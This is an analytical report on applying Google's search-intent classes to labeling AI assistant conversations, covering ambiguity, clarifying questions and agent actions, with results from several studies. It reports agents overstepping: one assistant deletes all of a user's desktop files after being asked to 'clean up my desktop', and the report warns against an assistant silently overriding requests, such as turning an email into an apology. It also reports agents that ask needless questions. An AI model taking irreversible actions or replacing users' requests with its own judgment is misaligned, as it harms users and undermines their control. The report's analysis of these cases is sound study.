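The likelihoods helped slightly with written questions and made the results worse for images. They also did not help in a separate test of when to ask users for clarification, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model answered 65.9 percent of questions correctly when it never asked for clarification. A version of the method without likelihoods raised this to 68.3 percent by asking for clarification on 13 percent of the questions, while the version with likelihoods asked on only 1 percent and reached 66.3 percent.

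These tests measure whether a model can recognize ambiguity, which is easier than estimating shares. A model that put the planet at 60 percent and one that put the element at 60 percent would get the same entropy. Nahum and colleagues used labels that mark a question as ambiguous or clear, not counts of what real users meant, so their results cannot show how accurate the likelihoods were.

A model can also overlook a meaning before it estimates anything. The method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no alternative meanings for about 17 percent of 830 ambiguous general-knowledge questions. Sampling a model repeatedly may not reveal the missed meanings either. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave coding models programming tasks with missing details and collected ten programs for each task. In one group of tests, all ten programs behaved the same way on 50 to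 73 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test. A developer who took that consistency to mean the prompt was clear would often be wrong.

Models are therefore more useful for suggesting meanings than for deciding how common they are. For frequent prompts, a developer could check the shares against conversations in which users later made their meaning clear, though this would miss people who gave up or never noticed the mistake. If 60 percent of 400 representative users clarified that they meant the planet, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to put the share below the 70 percent at which a becomes as good as c.

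## What the classes leave out when the task is a conversation

Google designed its classes for a single query and a list of results, and there are at least five objections to using them for conversations. A developer could know exactly what share of people mean the planet by "Tell me about mercury" and still train an assistant that handles conversations badly. No published study seems to have tested the classes for this use, so the objections and replies are this report's own unless a source is named.

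### One user instead of a population

The classes describe everyone in a locale who enters a query, but an assistant answers one person and can often see what that person wrote earlier. If a user has just said that a thermometer broke on the kitchen floor, "Tell me about mercury" is about the metal, even though most people who write those words mean the planet.

Google already narrows the population in a similar way when it gives raters a user's location, as with [verbena] in Austin and Flint. Earlier messages can narrow the population further, so that a labeler considers only people who would have written the whole conversation. Bayes' rule, used earlier for the wording of a query, shows how much difference a message makes:

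P(element | c) / P(planet | c) = [P(element) / P(planet)] × [P(c | element) / P(c | planet)]

Here c is the earlier conversation, and every probability is for people who go on to write "Tell me about mercury". Suppose 40 percent of them mean the element and 60 percent the planet, so the first ratio on the right is about 0.67. If those who mean the element are 100 times as likely as the others to have mentioned a broken thermometer, the odds become about 67 to 1, and the element's share rises to more than 98 percent. If the only clue is a chemistry question from last month, and those who mean the element are perhaps twice as likely to have asked it, their share rises to only 57 percent. An assistant that treated the old question as decisive would be wrong for the other 43 percent.

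OpenAI addresses this problem in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection in the October 29, 2026 revision covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In one example, about a user comparing job offers, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model may use priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them.

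The blogger thezvi describes two further examples in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask, before it places the order, whether to add a note about the allergy. In the other, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still give both sides, because the remark was not a request for partisan news.

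Labelers can apply the same reasoning when they have the same evidence. In ordinary preference labeling they see the conversation so far, as Zhang, Knox and Choi point out. But they may not see the user's stored memories or email, and privacy is a good reason to withhold this data. A labeler who doesn't know about the allergy would probably prefer the response that orders dinner without asking.

The classes also depend on having many users in the same situation, which is rare in a long conversation. A developer can estimate what thousands of people meant by the same opening message, but hardly any two people write the same twenty messages, so the labeler has to judge what one person meant. The classes are most useful for opening messages and for later ones that the conversation does little to explain.

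### Prompts without a short list of meanings

Raters can list the main meanings of [mercury] in a few minutes. Many prompts have no such list because they leave open the answer's length, audience, purpose or limits. Open-ended queries like these far outnumbered ambiguous ones in the sample that Malaviya and his colleagues classified.

A user might write "Make this email better" and paste in a draft. The assistant has to decide how long the email should be, how formal, how much of the wording to keep, whether to add anything and how to lay it out. If 70 percent of users wanted the same thing on each of these five decisions, and their preferences on one were unrelated to their preferences on the others, only 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, would want the most popular choice on all five. If an interpretation had to settle all five, this prompt would have no dominant interpretation, even though each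 decision has a clear favorite.

A labeler can get around this by classifying possible changes one at a time, much as Google's raters consider several intents for [harvard]. The classes in this table are guesses, but most people would probably agree with them:

| Possible change to the email | Class |
|---|---|
| Correct the spelling and grammar | Dominant |
| Rewrite unclear sentences | Dominant |
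| Make it much shorter | Common |
| Make it more formal | Common |
| Turn it into a list of points | Reasonable minor |
| Translate it into another language | Unlikely minor |
| Promise the recipient a refund | No chance |

The table would help a labeler reject a polished response that promises a refund, or one that corrects the spelling but leaves a confusing paragraph unchanged. It would help less in choosing between two competent rewrites, one shorter and one more formal, because many users want each.

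Classifying changes separately can also produce a combination that few people want. Suppose 40 percent of users want a short, informal email, 35 percent want a long, formal one, and 25 percent want a short, formal one. Then 65 percent want it short and 60 percent want it formal. An assistant that followed both majorities would write a short, formal email, which only 25 percent of users want.

Labelers would do better to list a few typical situations, such as a note to a colleague or a complaint to a landlord, and judge the whole response in each. The user's draft usually shows which situation applies. If an email begins "Hey Sam", a labeler can rule out most of the formal options without knowing what other users want.

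Language models may not be much help in finding these open decisions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared ten models' reasons for judging questions ambiguous with people's reasons. The models cited shared names more often than people did, as with several fictional characters called Ben Stone. They cited scope less often, as with a question about where fighting happened in the First World War, which could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. A list drafted by such a model would probably include both the planet and the element for "mercury" but might not mention how much of an email to rewrite. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may not have the same bias.

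### Labels given before the user replies

Suppose a labeler compares a good answer about the planet with the question "Do you mean the planet or the element?" The question has not helped the user yet, so if she has to choose at that point, she may well prefer the answer. An assistant trained on many such choices would learn to guess the user's meaning instead of asking.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why assistants so often assume one meaning, but they did not test it on human labelers. Their alternative was to use the simulated users described in the previous section, so that the conversation continues before anyone labels it.

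Three small models were trained and tested on 1,960 questions that people had typed into Google. The table gives each model's score from 0 to 100, which rewards finding the expected answers and penalizes wrong ones. The ordinary labels came from a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single responses.

| How the model responds | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
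| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks first, before training on preferences | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks first, ordinary labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks first, labels given after the reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, labels given after the reply | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ordinary labels made little difference to Gemma's questions and made Llama 3's slightly worse. Labels given after the reply raised all three scores by 4 to 6 points more than ordinary labels did. This supports the claim that a labeler cannot easily recognize a useful question without seeing how the conversation continues.

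The results in the last row are less encouraging. These models could answer immediately or ask a clarifying question, and they asked on 56 to 61 percent of questions. They scored only 3 to 4 points higher than models that never asked. The Llama 2 version's decisions agreed with people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices. It was better at recognizing when a question was clear and its own answer would be correct.

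The scores for models that always asked may also be too high. The researchers had GPT-4 play the users and gave it the answer each one expected. They discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still include a hint. Asking raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, even though those questions had only one accepted answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but hints would have the same effect. The scoring also included no penalty for the user's trouble in replying.

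Su and Cardie provide separate evidence that assistants rarely ask for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from the same collection, 575 of which were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones.

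Su and Cardie argue that training rewards models for answers that people rate as helpful, so the models learn not to reveal uncertainty. They did not test this explanation, and their results allow others. They asked the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged the models from asking questions. Most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness of ambiguity came from overusing the label.

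Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask clarifying questions. The average share of correct answers rose from 46 to 55 percent for ambiguous questions and from 54 to 67 percent for clear ones. A passage about the planet Mercury can improve an answer about the planet, but it isn't evidence that the user meant the planet. Assistants that search the web before answering could easily make the same mistake.

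The objection is a good reason to label longer exchanges, but it doesn't count against the classes. Labeling after the user replies still requires a list of meanings, because somebody has to decide which users to simulate. For "Tell me about mercury", one simulated user would say "the planet" and another "the element", and a labeler would then score what each received. If the list lacked a third meaning, nobody would discover that the assistant's question had left it out.

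This takes much more work than an ordinary comparison. Zhang and colleagues generated six possible clarifying questions for each prompt. For a prompt with three meanings, a human labeler would have to read 18 continued conversations. The classes could reduce the work. A prompt with a strongly dominant meaning can get an ordinary label, and labelers can save the longer method for prompts whose users are more evenly divided.

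### Acting on the wrong meaning

Someone who opens a search result about the wrong Mercury can go back and choose another. But an agent (an assistant that takes actions such as editing files or sending messages) that misreads a request may do something the user cannot reverse. An earlier edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files on a user's desktop when asked to "clean up my desktop".

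Even a dominant interpretation can be too uncertain to act on. The earlier calculation of when to ask gave a wrong answer a value of 0. If a wrong action is instead worth −10 and the assistant is 95 percent sure of the user's meaning, acting is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45. Asking is then better whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.55, compared with 0.05 in the earlier calculation.

Recent experiments suggest that many agents proceed when they should ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 500 real reports of software problems, each with tests that check whether a fix works. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of every report, leaving out details such as code and error messages. It also played the user, who had the full report and used only that report to answer the agent's questions.

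In the first experiment, six models tried to fix the software using the full report, the short one, or the short one with an instruction to ask the user questions. Every model fixed significantly more problems when it asked questions than when it had only the short report, by up to 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 made up for the missing details best, reaching 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports. Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own.

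The second experiment tested whether agents asked questions at the right times. Each agent got a full or a short report and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral instruction allowed questions if something was unclear, and a strong one described them as critical to success.

| Model | Did not ask about a short report: neutral | Strong | Asked about a full report: neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
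| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 tell the two kinds of report apart. It made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek about almost nothing, while Qwen never asked. A developer can't rely on an instruction to ask more questions, because some agents will ask at the wrong times.

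Agents also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually read the software's code first and then asked about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions as Qwen did from six. Agents wasted some questions on things the user could not be expected to know, and others on things they could have found in the code. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks and used the results to train models to ask better questions.

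These experiments have limited bearing on the objection because Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how often problems went unsolved, not how often guesses caused harm. They used a test environment, so failed repairs didn't delete anyone's files. The short reports also lacked information, which isn't quite the same as having two meanings, and the simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one. The study does show that agents from 2024 and 2025 often went ahead without details they needed.

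Labelers can meet this objection by judging separately how likely a meaning is and how bad it would be to act on it by mistake. Raters already set likelihood aside under Google's rules for pornography. For an agent, a labeler could note what would happen if the agent acted on each plausible meaning by mistake, and whether the user could undo it. Moving files from a desktop into a folder is easy to reverse, but deleting them may not be, so an agent should be much surer of the user's meaning before deleting anything.

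This would change how labelers treat unlikely meanings. In search, raters lose little by ignoring an unlikely minor interpretation. But if 3 percent of the people who say "clean up my desktop" keep their only copy of something there, they are the best reason not to delete anything. An agent can often avoid the choice by starting with a step that suits everyone, such as listing the files it proposes to remove.

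OpenAI gave similar advice in 2025, saying that an assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask questions as appropriate. The 2026 revision made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override, for example by saying that they do want an empty desktop.

### What people mean and what they would want

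The last objection is that people do not always ask for what would help them most. Google's classes depend on what users have in mind when they type a query. A better-informed user might have had something else in mind, and an assistant that knows more about the subject could tell them so.

Google's rule for [is egg salad healthy] excludes plain recipes, even as a likely next step. This makes sense for a search engine, where the user can type another query and get a new page of results. In a conversation, though, the assistant could answer the health question and offer to suggest a lighter recipe. A labeler who applied Google's rule strictly might count that offer against the response, even if many users would welcome it.

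The danger is that an assistant could use the same reasoning to replace a request with something it considers better. OpenAI tried to address both problems in its 2026 Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models have to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. But the Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage thezvi quotes.

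OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. GPT can raise that possibility and help the user consider it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. If the user asks for a better version of the email, GPT can improve it and suggest waiting until tomorrow to send it, but should not turn it into an apology without saying so.

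Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, attend to people's underlying goals, respect their right to make their own decisions, and care about their long-term well-being. Anthropic also considers it important whether people who come to rely on Claude would endorse that reliance on reflection.

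Both companies therefore want an assistant to look beyond the literal request, within limits. They differ mainly in approach, and thezvi contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A labeling project could turn OpenAI's warning into a fairly simple instruction, such as to mark down any response that acts on a goal the user has not adopted. Anthropic's text leaves more to the labelers' judgment, which may be better in unusual cases but would probably lead them to disagree more often.

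Neither text describes what the models reliably do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

One of the harder cases is a user who asks the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The user's considered wish conflicts with their present one, and knowing how many people want cake does not help the assistant choose between them. OpenAI says GPT should check with the user first and place the order if they confirm. thezvi would let users make the earlier request more binding.

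The best reply to this objection is to have labelers judge separately whether the response does what the user most likely meant and whether the user, having read the answer, would welcome anything else it adds. The classes are suitable for the first judgment. Few people want a recipe when they ask whether egg salad is healthy, but far more might want one after reading that it is high in fat, and the classes do not measure how many would.

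A developer could estimate that second share by making the offer to a sample of users and counting how many accept. If 30 percent do, the extra sentence is probably worth including, while a full recipe would still annoy the other 70 percent. Acceptance is a poorer measure of a warning's value, because a user who sends the angry email anyway may still have been glad of the suggestion to wait. The developer would have to ask users whether they found the warning useful.
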